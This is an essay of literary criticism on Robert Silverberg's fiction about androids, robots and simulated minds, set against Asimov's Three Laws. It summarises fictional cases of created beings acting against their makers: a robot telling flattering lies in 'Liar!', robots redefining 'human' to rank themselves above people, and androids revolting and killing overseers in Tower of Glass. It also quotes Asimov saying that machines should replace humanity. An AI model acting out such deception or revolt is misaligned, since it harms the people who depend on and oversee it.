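# Robert Silverberg on artificial minds in his fiction and essays

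## Silverberg, Asimov and the robot story

Robert Silverberg (born 1935) is an American science fiction writer and editor. Since the 1950s he has written about artificial minds, meaning any made being or machine that thinks, whether built of metal, grown in a vat or run as a program. He never set out a doctrine on the subject, so readers have to infer his views from his stories and novels, the introductions to his anthologies, his interviews, and the magazine column he has written since 1978. The obvious comparison is with Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), whose Three Laws of Robotics came into common use among writers of robot stories. The two men co-wrote a robot novel, *The Positronic Man* (1992), and after Asimov's death Silverberg took over his page in the magazine named after Asimov.

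### Silverberg's career

Silverberg began selling stories while he was a student at Columbia University. He published forty-nine science fiction stories in 1956 alone, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Silverberg, Robert*, and won a Hugo Award, one of the genre's main prizes, as the most promising new author. Much of this was piecework. Silverberg told the critic Rob Latham, in *Man in the Maze* (2020), that four of the magazines bought a monthly quota of stories from regular writers, sight unseen, as long as the writers followed house policy. When the magazine market collapsed at the end of the decade, he mostly left science fiction.

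He came back in the 1960s, when editors and paperback publishers would let him write more or less what he liked. Between about 1967 and 1976 he produced twenty-three novels and some sixty stories, including *Dying Inside* (1972), about a telepath who is losing his gift. Two of these works bear closely on artificial minds. In the novel *Tower of Glass* (1970), a race of androids seeks emancipation, and the story "Good News from the Vatican" (1971) is about the election of a robot pope. Silverberg calls his work of 1968 to 1973 "the heart of my oeuvre". He then stopped writing for about four years, returned with the planetary romance *Lord Valentine's Castle* (1980), and published novels, most of them less intense, until 2003. He has since retired from fiction.

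He has also edited or co-edited more than seventy anthologies. Baen Books lists his *Men and Machines* among the main collections of robot stories, and late in life he edited another, *Robots Through the Ages* (2023), with Bryan Thomas Schmidt. According to Publishers Weekly, it includes work by seventeen authors, going back to an 1899 story by Ambrose Bierce about a chess-playing automaton. His column, "Reflections", has run longer than any of his series. Silverberg writes in *Advertisements for Myself* (*Asimov's Science Fiction*, 2023) that it started in the magazine *Galileo*, moved to *Amazing Stories*, and reached *Asimov's* in 1994.

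### Čapek's revolt and Asimov's answer

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. The initials stand for "Rossum's Universal Robots", and *robota* is Czech for forced labour. In the play, a company makes synthetic people who take over nearly all human work. Humans lose their sense of purpose and the birth rate plunges, while the robots, according to Michigan Tech's summary, begin to perceive their own worth and rights. Then the robots revolt and kill everyone except one man. According to Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*, they spare him on condition that he work to recover the lost formula for making more robots.

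Čapek's robots are made of flesh, and SF Encyclopedia's *Robots* notes that later usage would class them as androids. The same entry reads the play as a comment on slavery, class and race, which fits the word Čapek chose. Čapek himself stressed the loss of control, telling a London paper after the premiere that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands" (quoted in Jordan, *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*). Later writers could therefore take up either of two themes from the play, inventors losing control of what they make or masters exploiting those who work for them.

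*Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), by the computing specialist Roger Clarke, quotes Asimov's recollection that the science fiction of his youth seemed to have only one robot plot, in which the robot destroys its creator, and that he grew tired of it. From 1940 he wrote stories whose robots were, he recalled, "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". In a 1980 essay quoted in Brown's *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death* (2012), he wrote that a robot should meet safety standards like any other machine. His robots would be sympathetic "because they couldn't help it", not merely because they happened to be nice. The Czech writer Jaroslav Veis, in *Robot, the Most Famous Czech, Celebrates 100 Years* (2021), calls Čapek the robot's intellectual father and Asimov its adoptive one.

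Asimov wrote against the fear that created beings will turn on their makers, which he called the "Frankenstein complex." He first used the term in the story "Little Lost Robot" (1947). He somewhat exaggerated how common this fear was in the fiction he was reacting to. Murderous and lecherous robots appeared in the pulp magazines of the early 1930s, but the SF Encyclopedia finds little sign of a Frankenstein complex in stories from around 1940. By then sentimental robots were in fashion. Lester del Rey had published "Helen O'Loy" (1938), in which a man marries an ideal mechanical woman, and Eando Binder had begun a series about Adam Link, a decent but misunderstood robot.

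The fear of robots returned after the atom bomb. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." (1947), robots directed to serve people and guard them from harm do so so zealously that they drug or lobotomise anyone who is unhappy. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), small robots hunt soldiers. Most robot stories of the 1950s centred on a conflict of this sort. Silverberg learned his trade in this market, and he inherited both Asimov's well-behaved robots and a decade of other writers' objections to them.

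### The Three Laws

Asimov first stated the Three Laws of Robotics together in "Runaround", which appeared in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1942. In his fiction the manufacturer builds them into every robot's "positronic" brain. In plain words:

1. A robot must not hurt a human being, or stand by while one gets hurt.
2. It must do what human beings tell it to do, unless that would break the First Law.
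3. It must keep itself safe, unless that would break the First or the Second.

It is a little unclear who invented the Three Laws of Robotics, because Asimov and his editor, John W. Campbell Jr., each credited the other. Asimov said that Campbell formulated all three in a conversation in December 1940. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's early stories. In *Robert Silverberg's Reflections* (2015), Silverberg divides the credit, saying that Campbell suggested a general version and Asimov made it explicit.

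When two of the laws conflict, a robot must follow the higher-ranked one. It must refuse an order to strike someone, because the First Law outranks the Second, but it must obey an order to walk into a furnace, because the Second outranks the Third. It may defend itself only in ways that injure nobody. Clarke notes that a robot apparently has to submit even if a human being orders its destruction, and he describes the role the Second Law gives robots as that of slaves. The three laws don't oblige human beings to do anything for robots.

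The ranking of the laws is absolute on paper, but in the stories it works more like a balance of forces. Each law sets up a potential in the robot's brain, the strength of the potential varies with the circumstances, and the strongest one decides what the robot does. The plot of "Runaround" depends on this. Two men at a mining station on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a distant pool, near which there is a danger to the robot. One of the men gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy forward only weakly. Speedy was also expensive, and his makers had strengthened his Third Law, so the push away from danger is unusually strong, and it grows as he gets closer. At a certain distance the push and pull are equal, and Speedy circles the pool there, babbling as if drunk.

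If the Laws were strictly ranked, even a casual order would always override self-preservation, and there would be no story. The men first try to shift the balance by putting a corrosive chemical in Speedy's way, but he just settles into a new path. Then one of the men, Powell, walks out into the lethal heat. When Speedy sees a human being in danger, the First Law overrides both of the weaker forces and frees the robot.

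### What Asimov's optimism amounts to

People often call Asimov an optimist about robots. He believed that intelligent machines can be dangerous, but that the danger is an engineering problem, like the danger from any powerful machine, and that competent people will solve it. In a 1976 conversation, which Ingersoll (1987) edited for print as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov*, Asimov rejected the idea of robots as monsters because their builders will "know enough to build safeguards into them".

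The other half of the optimism concerns people's fear of robots, which is mostly prejudice if the safeguards work. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* sums up Asimov's view of this fear as ignorance and superstition, with the self-interest of the rich and powerful behind them. In his first robot story, "Robbie" (1940), a mother distrusts her daughter's mechanical nursemaid until it saves the girl from being hit by a tractor. In "Evidence" (1946), a robot can win an election only by persuading the voters that he is human, and then does the job far better than the man he replaced.

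Later in the same conversation, Asimov said that machines should replace humanity once they are intelligent enough to do so, because *Homo sapiens* has no divine right to the top position.

His plots also fit poorly with his confidence in the laws, because most of them depend on the laws going wrong. In "Liar!" (1941) a robot that can read minds counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everyone what they want to hear, and the lies do more damage than the truth would have. In "Little Lost Robot" staff must work briefly in mild radiation, and their robots keep dragging them out of it. The authorities therefore order some robots without the clause that forbids them to stand by while a person comes to harm. Clarke explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it, and then be free to let it fall. Asimov cheerfully remarked that the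 laws held "just enough ambiguity" to keep him supplied with plots. Clarke, who examined the stories as a test of the design, concluded that the laws were mainly a literary device and that Asimov had himself uncovered many of their weaknesses.

The most serious failure comes in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974). The Second Law requires a robot to obey human beings, and two advanced robots have to work out whether that means obeying a child, a fool or a criminal. They decide to obey whoever is fit to command by mind, character and knowledge, regardless of bodily form. By this standard, each recognises the other as a human being, and a fitter one than the rest. The robots are working properly and still follow all three laws, but they count themselves as the people whom the laws protect. The website Asimov Reviews points out that Asimov redefined "human being" in other books too, but never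 explored the idea as thoroughly as here.

### How far a story shows what its author thinks

"That Thou Art Mindful of Him" made Asimov's readers indignant, and some wrote to ask how he could revive the Frankenstein theme after denouncing it for so many years. In the 1976 conversation, he explained that an editor had asked for the ultimate robot story, that the only way to write one was to get around the Three Laws, and that he was not going to let his beliefs get in the way of a good plot. He added that the point of a story is often, but not always, something its author believes. Someone who read only this story would think Asimov's opinion of robots was the opposite of what it was.

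The warning applies more strongly to Silverberg, who wrote far more to order than Asimov did. A menacing machine in one of his 1950s magazine stories may reflect only what an editor was buying that month. His work from 1968 to 1973 is better evidence because he chose its subjects and endings freely. Even there he keeps his distance. When Latham asked about the "cool, ironic distance" in his fiction, Silverberg replied that he had approached the world that way since childhood. A character's sneer or prayer in these stories is therefore not evidence of Silverberg's own view unless he endorses it elsewhere. The fiction can show where he repeatedly places the reader's sympathy, and a pattern across several stories is much better evidence of that than any one plot.

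The best evidence of Silverberg's beliefs is what he has written in his own name. He describes his column "Reflections" as an "ongoing autobiography of my life and mind", a place for his thoughts, opinions and prejudices, which is a strong reason to read the columns as statements of his own views. However, he jokes a good deal, and he concedes that some of the older pieces may now look "ideologically obsolete". The magazine's archive, Asimov's Science Fiction's *Editorials by Sheila Williams*, lists his columns from 2005 onwards, and those on robots date from 2015 to 2024, some forty-five years or more after *Tower of Glass*. They are good evidence of what he thought in his eighties, but not conclusive evidence of what he meant in 1970.

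Silverberg's introductions and author's notes fall between his essays and his fiction as evidence of his views. He writes them in his own voice and about particular stories, but often to explain how a piece came about or to recommend it to a reader. His interviews are more useful on the conditions he worked under than on what his stories mean. When Latham pressed him about science fiction and myth, he answered that he had little to say that he had not already said in the stories. He was declining to interpret them, but his answer implies that he did express views in them, so it would be a mistake to discard them as evidence and rely only on the essays. *The Positronic Man* is the weakest evidence, because Silverberg was expanding a story for which Asimov had already supplied the robot, plot and ending.

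## Created beings who ask to be recognised

Silverberg's *Tower of Glass* (1970) is the strongest evidence that his sympathies lie with created beings. He wrote it during the years when he chose his own subjects, and the magazine *Galaxy* serialised it from April to June 1970. According to SFF Remembrance's *Serial Review*, it was a finalist for both the Hugo and the Nebula and lost both to Larry Niven's *Ringworld*.

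### Krug's androids

Simeon Krug, the novel's central character, is a sixty-year-old industrialist who got rich by inventing androids. They are flesh-and-blood people, grown in vats from DNA that his factories assemble out of simple chemicals. They spend two years in sealed chambers, come out with adult bodies and empty minds, and then need one to four years of training. Thor Watchman, the android who runs Krug's largest building site, is only nine or ten years old. He is an alpha, the most intelligent of three grades. For every alpha, the factories make a hundred betas and a thousand gammas. Krug gave all androids red skin and no body hair so that nobody would mistake them for ordinary humans.

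Customers buy androids rather than hire them, the law counts them as property, and Silverberg's narrator calls them slaves. They exist to do work that machines do badly. By 2218, when the story starts, the human population has shrunk, and computer-run robots can sweep streets and staff factories but make poor butlers, nannies and cooks.

Krug is not especially cruel. When a falling block of glass kills several of his workers, he reflects that they were only androids, but that a life is a life, and he is angry at the waste, though he is equally angry about the wasted energy and time. Fantasy Literature's *Tower of Glass by Robert Silverberg* describes him as regarding androids as mere tools. That fits how he uses them, but he is less consistent than it suggests. He is proud of having made synthetic human beings rather than machines, and he feels closer to Watchman than to almost anyone.

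Krug's secretary, Leon Spaulding, makes the legal line between people and androids look even odder. Spaulding is an "ectogene". His parents died before he was conceived, and technicians later combined their frozen egg and sperm and grew him in an artificial womb. He has had full human rights since birth, including the right to inherit. No mother carried either Spaulding or Watchman, but the law treats Spaulding as a person and Watchman as property because of where their first cells came from. Spaulding is uneasy about being so close to that line, and he compensates by despising androids.

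### Church and party

The androids disagree about how to get free. Most of those on Krug's site, including all the gammas and nearly three-quarters of the betas, belong to a church that worships him and that no human knows exists. Its scripture retells Genesis with Krug as the creator and the vats as his first work. In a later passage, he sends the androids out to serve like the slaves in Egypt, tells them this is a test of their souls, and promises to release them if they bear it without complaint. Krug never made this promise. Worshippers recite the three-letter "words" of the genetic code as a litany and pray for the day when womb and vat will be one.

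The Android Equality Party wants a constitutional amendment, seats in Congress and citizenship. Watchman, a senior figure in the church, has no patience with it. He expects that the party will one day get three or four alphas into Congress and that androids will still be property afterwards.

Silverberg brings the two groups together through a killing. Spaulding is curious about a dome, in fact the chapel, that two betas won't let him enter. To draw him away, Watchman has a gamma run up shouting that assassins are attacking Krug. Meanwhile, two alphas from the party have cornered Krug to ask for his support. One of them, Cassandra Nucleus, is trying to press a data cube with the party's arguments into his hand, and he is holding her off. Spaulding runs up, sees the struggle and shoots her through the chest.

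The penalty for murdering a human being is erasure of the killer's personality. But Cassandra Nucleus belonged to a transport company in Labrador, so Spaulding has only destroyed property and faces no charge. Krug accepts liability. He tells Watchman to have the lawyers pay whatever the owner asks, to put out a statement about a regrettable accident, and to keep the body frozen until the company claims it. The lawyer points out that an alpha's testimony counts for little anyway. When he hears that the other party member saw everything, the lawyer suggests that Krug buy the witness, who could hardly make trouble for his own master. Watchman talks him out of this because the news would bring the party ten million new members. SFF Remembrance reports that Krug compensates the owner and the suit ends.

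The plot doesn't need the lawyer's suggestion, which seems to be there to make the reader feel what ownership means. It is one of the places where Silverberg's own attitude is easiest to see. But the androids are not blameless. Watchman's lie about assassins sent Spaulding running to the scene with a weapon, and when Watchman later explains the shooting to the dead woman's colleague, he leaves out that he invented them.

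The two argue beside the body in the snow. The party man says androids already outnumber humans five to one, that humans secretly fear them, and that even a hint of a threat, kept within the constitution, will win them equality. Watchman replies that the human economy depends on owning androids. He says humans tolerate the party because its demands are symbolic, and that humans would lobotomise or execute its leaders if the demands became serious. He thinks change can come only when humans give up their power willingly. The other alpha calls this naive because Watchman credits humans with virtues they do not have.

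Watchman is probably right about the party's chances but wrong about everything else. His own plan depends entirely on Krug's goodwill, and he has just watched Krug treat a killing as a matter of compensation. He gets round this by saying that he worships the idea of Krug as maker and redeemer, not the man himself. To him, the man who sent for the lawyers is only one manifestation of that idea, and not the most important one.

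### The voice Krug does not answer

The tower of the title is a glass transmitter 1,500 metres high. An observatory has picked up a repeating pattern of pulses from a nebula three hundred light years away, and Krug is spending billions on the tower so that he can send a reply faster than light. He has always thought it a kind of madness for human beings to believe that they are the only intelligent creatures in the universe. In a speech that he composes in his head but can't say aloud, he explains that if you hear a voice you answer it, and that this is the main thing about being human.

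Three chapters later, two androids, also intelligent beings of another kind, walk up and speak to Krug, and he bellows for Spaulding to get rid of them. Silverberg sharpens the contrast between Krug's attitudes to aliens and androids in other scenes. Krug is horrified to learn that nothing resembling a human could live at the source of the signal, but he is content once his astronomer tells him to forget how strange these brothers are and think of the brotherhood. He can accept hypothetical creatures that feed on radiation as kin. Shortly before the killing, he wonders whom he might trust as a partner in "shunting", a fashionable way for people to share one another's minds. He realises that he has no secrets from Watchman, but recoils when he remembers that Watchman is an android.

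None of the characters remarks on any of this, which makes it better evidence than a speech would be. It is hard to see why Silverberg arranged these scenes this way except to show a man who longs for contact with other minds but refuses it to the ones he made.

### From the shunt room to the revolt

Watchman eventually decides to appeal to Krug through his son Manuel, a playboy who is having an affair with an alpha called Lilith Meson. Lilith, who is part of the plan, disguises Manuel as an alpha and takes him through a gamma slum, and he agrees to speak to his father on the androids' behalf. He brings Krug one of the church's holy books.

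Krug is appalled. He forces Watchman to shunt with him, and Watchman sees in Krug's mind that he will never consider androids "anything more than manufactured slaves", as Weller puts it in *Tower of Glass by Robert Silverberg* (2019). Watchman tells the other androids that their god is false. They walk off the job all over the world, and some kill their overseers. Watchman brings down the tower. Krug attacks him in the ruins, and although Watchman is much stronger, he can't bring himself to harm his maker and lets Krug kill him. Krug then leaves everything to Manuel and sets off for the nebula by starship, in a hibernation that will last more than six hundred years.

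In outline, this is the kind of story Asimov complained of, in which created beings turn on their makers. Here they do so because they are people whom others own, not because they are defective, have outgrown their makers or have decided to take over the world. The androids have this grievance from the beginning, but they put up with it because they believe that their maker, Krug, will one day recognise them. He turns down their request twice, first from the party and then through Manuel. Those refusals might still have left some hope, because Krug could have been tired, badly advised or testing them again. Through the shunt, however, Watchman learns what Krug really thinks, and once he has told the others, they have no reason left to be patient.

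On this reading, Krug could have prevented the revolt without building any safeguard into the androids. The androids asked for little. Cassandra Nucleus wanted a few minutes of Krug's time and a public statement.

### Was the faith the real mistake?

The same events can also be read as the fault of the worshippers. In *Androids overthrow their god*, Wartick calls the religion "clearly false" and points out that its god flees the planet in the middle of its greatest crisis. He thinks the novel may be an attack on religion, though he allows that it could be argued either way. Krug is a businessman who promised nothing and could hardly keep or break a covenant he had never heard of. Even a kind and thoughtful manufacturer would have fallen short of what the androids believed about him, and would have had to tell them so sooner or later. Watchman had also had fair warning. His distinction between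 Krug and the idea of Krug meant that nothing the real man did could count against the faith, so it eventually failed all at once.

Much in the text supports this reading, and it explains some things better than the first reading does, such as the speed of the collapse. The androids' society fell apart quickly because androids everywhere had placed their hopes in one man. SFF Remembrance describes the shunt a little differently from Weller, stressing Krug's disdain for being treated as a god.

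But the false belief does not explain why the androids were angry. If anything, the church had kept the peace by teaching them to accept slavery as a test. Suppose Krug had told Manuel that he was no god but would support the amendment. The religion would have been just as false, and its believers might have been embarrassed, but the androids would have had a real chance of getting what they had been praying for. In Weller's account, Watchman learns that Krug regards him as a slave, and he cannot bear it. Learning only that Krug was mortal might have hurt him much less.

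A better objection is that Krug's recognition might not have been enough. He doesn't make the laws, and if Watchman is right about the economy, the other owners would have fought the amendment whatever Krug said. In that case the blame lies with a whole society that lives off its slaves, not just with one stubborn man. This weakens the case against Krug personally, but it doesn't weaken the androids' grievance.

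### Sympathy and its limits

Silverberg gives the androids faults. Alphas look down on gammas, and Lilith jokes that alphas should be more equal than the rest. She uses Manuel, with Watchman's help. The fate of Clissa, Manuel's wife, is the hardest part to reconcile with a simple message of sympathy. After the accident at the tower, Spaulding says that the dead were only androids, and Clissa shouts at him that they were people, with names and dreams. During the revolt, androids kill her, apparently after raping her. SFF Remembrance finds this objectionable, partly because the book draws parallels with the American civil rights movement, which was still going on when Silverberg wrote it. A reader who already feared created beings could take Clissa's death as confirmation of that fear.

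Silverberg more likely meant the violence to show what slavery had done, as in *R.U.R.* and many other stories of slave revolts. He tells long stretches of the novel from Watchman's point of view, so the reader knows how Watchman prays, what he resents and whom he loves. Still, the details of the ending are not strong evidence of Silverberg's intent. SFF Remembrance complains that the book turns from a domestic drama into an apocalypse in about twenty pages, and suspects that he was rushing to meet a deadline. Speculiction's *Review of Tower of Glass by Robert Silverberg* (2018) calls the novel a "biblical robocalypse" and says that it only skims its ideas about android minds and religion. That seems too harsh on the earlier chapters, where Silverberg works out the law and the theology with some care. Those chapters are better evidence of his sympathies than the massacre is.

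### The robot who went to court

The idea for *The Positronic Man* (1992) was Asimov's, though the novel seems a natural companion to *Tower of Glass* because a created being in it asks for recognition and gets it. The novel expands "The Bicentennial Man", a novelette Asimov wrote alone for a planned anthology marking the United States bicentennial. The anthology fell through, and the story came out in February 1976 in the collection *Stellar-2* instead. The novel appeared in October 1992, six months after Asimov's death.

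The novelette already contains the whole argument. Andrew Martin, a household robot, has a gift for carving wood. His owner lets him keep part of what he earns, and he eventually goes to court to buy his freedom. The judge rules that nobody may deny freedom to an object whose mind is advanced enough to understand the idea and want it. Even after he is free, two men order him to undress and prepare to take him apart for fun, and he has to obey because the Second Law of Robotics still binds him. A member of his former owner's family rescues him, and the family then campaigns for a law to protect robots. Over the following decades, Andrew replaces his metal body with an organic one and asks the world's legislature to declare him a human being.

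The legislature keeps refusing to recognise Andrew as human. He concludes that people will tolerate an immortal robot but never an immortal human, so he arranges an operation that will make his brain decay. The robot surgeon takes him for a man and refuses to harm him until Andrew explains that he is a robot. The legislature gives way, and Andrew becomes legally human on the two-hundredth anniversary of his construction. He dies soon afterwards.

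Andrew's story is usually told as a triumph of patience, and he does very well compared with Krug's androids. But unlike them, he has money and a family that stands by him for generations, and he is asking only for himself. It is also grotesque that he has to give up a life that might have gone on indefinitely to satisfy the legislators, although his mind is the same before and after the operation. Asimov may have admired the sacrifice, but a reader can admire Andrew and still think badly of the people who required it.

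Andrew is weak evidence against the argument that denied recognition leads to revolt. Legislators refuse him repeatedly and he never rebels, but the Three Laws make it impossible for him to attack anyone, so it is impossible to tell how much of his patience is his own. Watchman, by contrast, says he has had no conditioning beyond an android's ordinary training, so when he spares Krug he does it out of devotion.

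It is difficult to say how much Silverberg contributed to this. He turned a novelette into a book of more than two hundred pages, so many of the scenes and much of the dialogue must be new. At most, the book shows that he was willing to write at novel length about a robot's claim to be a person. The view that such a claim can succeed through courts and good behaviour is Asimov's, and nothing in *Tower of Glass* suggests that Silverberg had reached it independently.

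### Flesh, metal and software

So far, the sympathy that is certainly Silverberg's own has gone to beings of flesh and blood. Krug's androids bleed, sleep and fall in love, and their bodies follow the human genetic plan with a few improvements. Sympathy for them is not enough evidence of sympathy for machines, and *Tower of Glass* itself gives some reason for caution. While touring the android factory, Manuel reflects that life would have been simpler with mechanical robots, because one can regard a robot as a thing and treat it as a thing. This is only Manuel's opinion, and he is weak and confused, but Silverberg does nothing to correct it. When Watchman plugs himself into the computer that runs the building site, he feels ecstasy, but there is no hint that the computer feels anything. The robot doorman in Lilith's building asks Manuel his business and lets him go up. The case for the androids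 even depends partly on the difference between people and machines, since part of the wrong done to them is that the law treats people as if they were appliances.

"Enter a Soldier. Later: Enter Another" (1989), which Silverberg wrote alone, follows artificial intelligence researchers who try to recreate the minds of historical figures as computer simulations. They succeed first with Francisco Pizarro, the Spanish conqueror of Peru, and then with Socrates, and they introduce the two. The simulations mostly talk, but they become curious about their own condition, which the researchers had not quite planned for. The story won the 1990 Hugo Award for best novelette.

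Pizarro and Socrates have no bodies, so Silverberg was evidently willing to imagine an inner life in something that runs on a computer. But they do not demand rights or freedom, and the story has no equivalent of Krug's refusal. They are also copies of men, so a reader who takes an interest in the simulated Socrates is largely taking an interest in Socrates, much as a reader who pities Watchman is pitying someone who is human in nearly every way except legal status. Andrew starts out as a metal servant with no human original, and he would settle the question if Silverberg had invented him. A fairer test is a machine he did invent, such as the robot he made pope.

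## How people receive capable machines

Silverberg's "Good News from the Vatican" (1971), which won the Nebula Award for best short story, is mostly about six tourists at a café in Rome and what they think of the robot who becomes pope. The robot appears only at the very end, as a tiny figure on a balcony, and speaks only the words of the papal blessing. Because the reader never learns what the robot thinks, the story is much better evidence of how Silverberg imagined people behaving when a machine takes over an important human job than of whether he sympathised with metal machines.

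### The café party

The pope has died unexpectedly, and after many days the cardinals still have not chosen between Cardinal Asciuga of Milan and Cardinal Carciofo of Genoa, so a robot cardinal has become the compromise candidate. According to the newspaper, Carciofo will withdraw in exchange for a bigger share of computer time next year, and the Vatican's own computer has been pressing the robot's case. The narrator supposes that such loyalty among machines is no surprise and says that it should not distress anyone, then that it "absolutely must not".

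The party is evenly split. Bishop FitzPatrick, Rabbi Mueller and the narrator, a sedate man who has never taken much interest in the Catholic Church, support the robot. Kenneth, Beverly and Miss Harshaw, whom the narrator calls the "swingers" of the group, oppose him.

The bishop argues mainly on administrative grounds. He has found that the Church claims 23,501,062 members in Yugoslavia out of a population of 23,575,194, which would leave 74,132 people who follow another religion or none. He got a figure about nine million lower from the computer in St Peter's, and he expects better information under a robot pope. He also thinks the election will bring robots and technically minded young people into the Church. He says of the deal with Carciofo that God wants there to be a pope, so any more politicking would be sinful. The rabbi looks forward to closer relations between the faiths, starting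 with a "time-sharing agreement" with the Dalai Lama. He is the only one of the six who has seen the candidate. He heard the robot speak at a congress in Beirut, and reports a fine voice, a gentle smile and a keen wit.

Kenneth has never seen the robot but is sure it is a shiny box on wheels, as he believes all robots are. The rabbi answers that the robot runs on treads, and that treads are not spiritually inferior to feet. Miss Harshaw objects that a robot is not a man, and says that she and many other flesh-and-blood Catholics will leave a church with a machine at its head. Kenneth makes a better point when he says, correctly, that somebody has fixed the election. A cardinal has traded his candidacy for computer hours, and the bishop objects only to Kenneth's harsh wording.

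Much of the comedy comes from how poorly these people respond to the occasion. They quarrel over the bill, which Kenneth never pays. The rabbi, who hires contractors to perform his congregation's bar mitzvahs, lectures on the names of angels while the cardinals count the votes. The bishop says that every era gets the pope it deserves and that a later one may want a whale, a cat or a mountain, but he looks so mournful that nobody can tell whether he approves. When the white smoke goes up, Beverly recites the Pledge of Allegiance while crossing herself, and all three objectors kneel. The new pope, Sixtus the Seventh, begins his blessing, switches on the jets under his arms, and rises over the square and out of sight. Kenneth then buys a round of drinks.

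### Who is the joke on?

The story most obviously satirizes the Church. In his teaching notes at Washington State University, Paul Brians reads it as a satire that takes the ecumenical movement, the effort to reunite the Christian churches, to absurd lengths. He points out that the human candidates' names mean "towel" and "artichoke". The inflated statistics and the robot's planned "plug-in" with the head programmer of the Greek Orthodox Church fit this reading.

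In *Science Fiction and Catholicism* (2019), Jim Clarke argues that an anti-Catholic streak is central to English-language speculative fiction. He traces it to the pamphlet wars after the Reformation, according to Grace's *Review of Science Fiction and Catholicism* (2022). Clarke gives a chapter to machine intelligence. Hamner's review of the book reports his argument that robot worshippers and robot popes let writers test how inclusive a universal Church is prepared to be. In most of the fiction Clarke discusses, an invented version of the Church represents superstition as opposed to reason.

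Silverberg's Church doesn't fit that pattern very well. His cardinals elect a robot and his bishop checks official figures against a computer, while fashionable laypeople resist. If he is mocking the Church, he is mocking it for being too eager to keep up with the times.

His own account makes hostility even less likely. In a note on Margins' *Good News from the Vatican* page, he calls the story "sly, playful" and says he wrote it on a lighthearted day in February 1971. It grew out of his private fantasy of being elected pope, which had amused him ever since he read Baron Corvo's *Hadrian the Seventh*, a novel about an obscure Englishman who becomes pope, although he is not a Christian of any kind. He adds that the robot is meant to be his own successor, a point he makes "very subtly indeed" at the end. The clue may be the robot's name, Sixtus the Seventh. The last real Pope Sixtus was the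 fifth, which would leave Silverberg as the sixth, and the archive of Asimov's Science Fiction lists a 2006 column by him called "Sixtus the Sixth".

Silverberg portrays the onlookers less favourably than the Church. The narrator wonders whether he supports the robot just because he enjoys the incongruity of a metal creature on St Peter's throne, or because he hopes that robots who get the papacy won't ask for anything else for a while. He decides that he could not be so unworthy and must be unusually sensitive to the needs of others. Yet nobody at the table asks what the robots need, or whether this one believes in God. The robot's supporters want efficiency, converts and a good show, and his opponents mostly dislike the look of him. Dunn (2019), in a review also titled *Good News from the Vatican*, reads the story as being about how people perceive the strengths, weaknesses and proper place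 of artificial intelligence. This reading has the most textual support, since most of the story is conversation at the café.

Another writer could have made the same plot into a more alarming story about machines taking over. A computer helps to choose a machine as head of the Church, a human rival steps aside in return for more computer time, and the narrator wonders whether the world will ever need another pope, since this one will be so easy to repair. Silverberg's narrator feels a twinge of unease at each of these facts and talks himself out of it. The plot doesn't settle whether he is right to, because the robot harms no one but has only just become pope when the story ends.

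Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Good News From the Vatican* (2018) raises the possibility that Silverberg is seriously suggesting a robot could be pope. It asks why a robot would not be a good choice, "especially with the doctrine of papal infallibility". The point about infallibility is weaker than it looks, because the doctrine covers certain solemn pronouncements by whoever holds the office and has never depended on the pope's intellect.

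In "Good News from the Vatican", the only onlooker who has met the robot cardinal admires him. Two hundred and fifty young Catholic robots are waiting at Des Moines airport to fly to Rome, and hundreds of robots stand among the crowd in the square. Like the androids of *Tower of Glass*, these robots have a religious life that the human characters know little about, but their church has just elected one of them pope. These details give some support to SF Encyclopedia's view that the story celebrates the robot's integration into human religious culture. That view is probably too strong, though, because the robot is already a cardinal when the story opens, and nobody mentions how the Church came to decide that a robot could receive baptism and holy orders.

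A real temple has since tried something close to what the bishop predicts, though its robot has no authority over anyone. *Can Spiritual Needs Be Met by Robots?* (Robison-Greene, 2020) describes Mindar, a million-dollar robot meant to revive a declining faith by delivering sermons at the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto. Silverberg titled his column "Do Androids Dream of Electric Popes?" that same spring.

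Asimov had written about both religious robots and robots in office. In "Reason" (1941), as Hamner recounts, a robot on a space station refuses to believe that creatures as inferior as men could have built it, and worships the station's energy converter. The two men in charge are outraged, but they leave it alone once they see that the station will run well anyway. The bishop's case for Sixtus is similarly practical. The robot politician in Asimov's "Evidence" can win only by passing for human, but Sixtus wins openly as a robot, and people who swore they could not accept him do so within a few minutes.

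### The man who tore up the diagram

Silverberg had written about the same subject much more grimly when he was twenty. According to his note on Fantastic Fiction, he wrote "The Macauley Circuit" in June 1955, when music synthesizers existed only in science fiction, and the magazine *Fantastic Universe* published it in August 1956. He revised it for his anthology *Men and Machines* (1968).

The narrator works in the twenty-third century as a "synthesizer-interpreter". Synthesizers play nearly all music, and interpreters like him decide how each piece should sound, adding ultrasonic tones that audiences feel but cannot hear. A technician named Macauley brings him a circuit that would let the synthesizer do the interpreting. Before Macauley can finish explaining it, Gregor Kolfmann bursts in with a club to smash the synthesizer. Kolfmann is a concert pianist in his eighties or nineties whom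 the machines have put out of work.

The narrator feels guilty and sets out to win the old man over. He plays Kolfmann a viola concerto that no human could perform. Then he uses an old recording of Kolfmann's dead piano teacher to fake a speech urging him to try the new instrument. Kolfmann sees through the trick, but it shakes him, and he agrees to learn. Within weeks he has mastered subtleties that took the narrator fifteen years, and his Chopin almost makes the narrator cry. During Kolfmann's version of Mozart's *Requiem*, the narrator looks at the circuit again and realises that, with a few small changes, the synthesizer could also compose. He tears up the diagram and throws a paperweight into the machine.

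He tells all this to some "gentlemen" who are apparently deciding whether to lock him up. In his defence, he argues that only intelligent beings make art, so a machine that composes original music must be an intelligent being. This one would be stronger and smarter than humans, so he concludes that its inventors have built humanity's successor and made everyone in the room obsolete.

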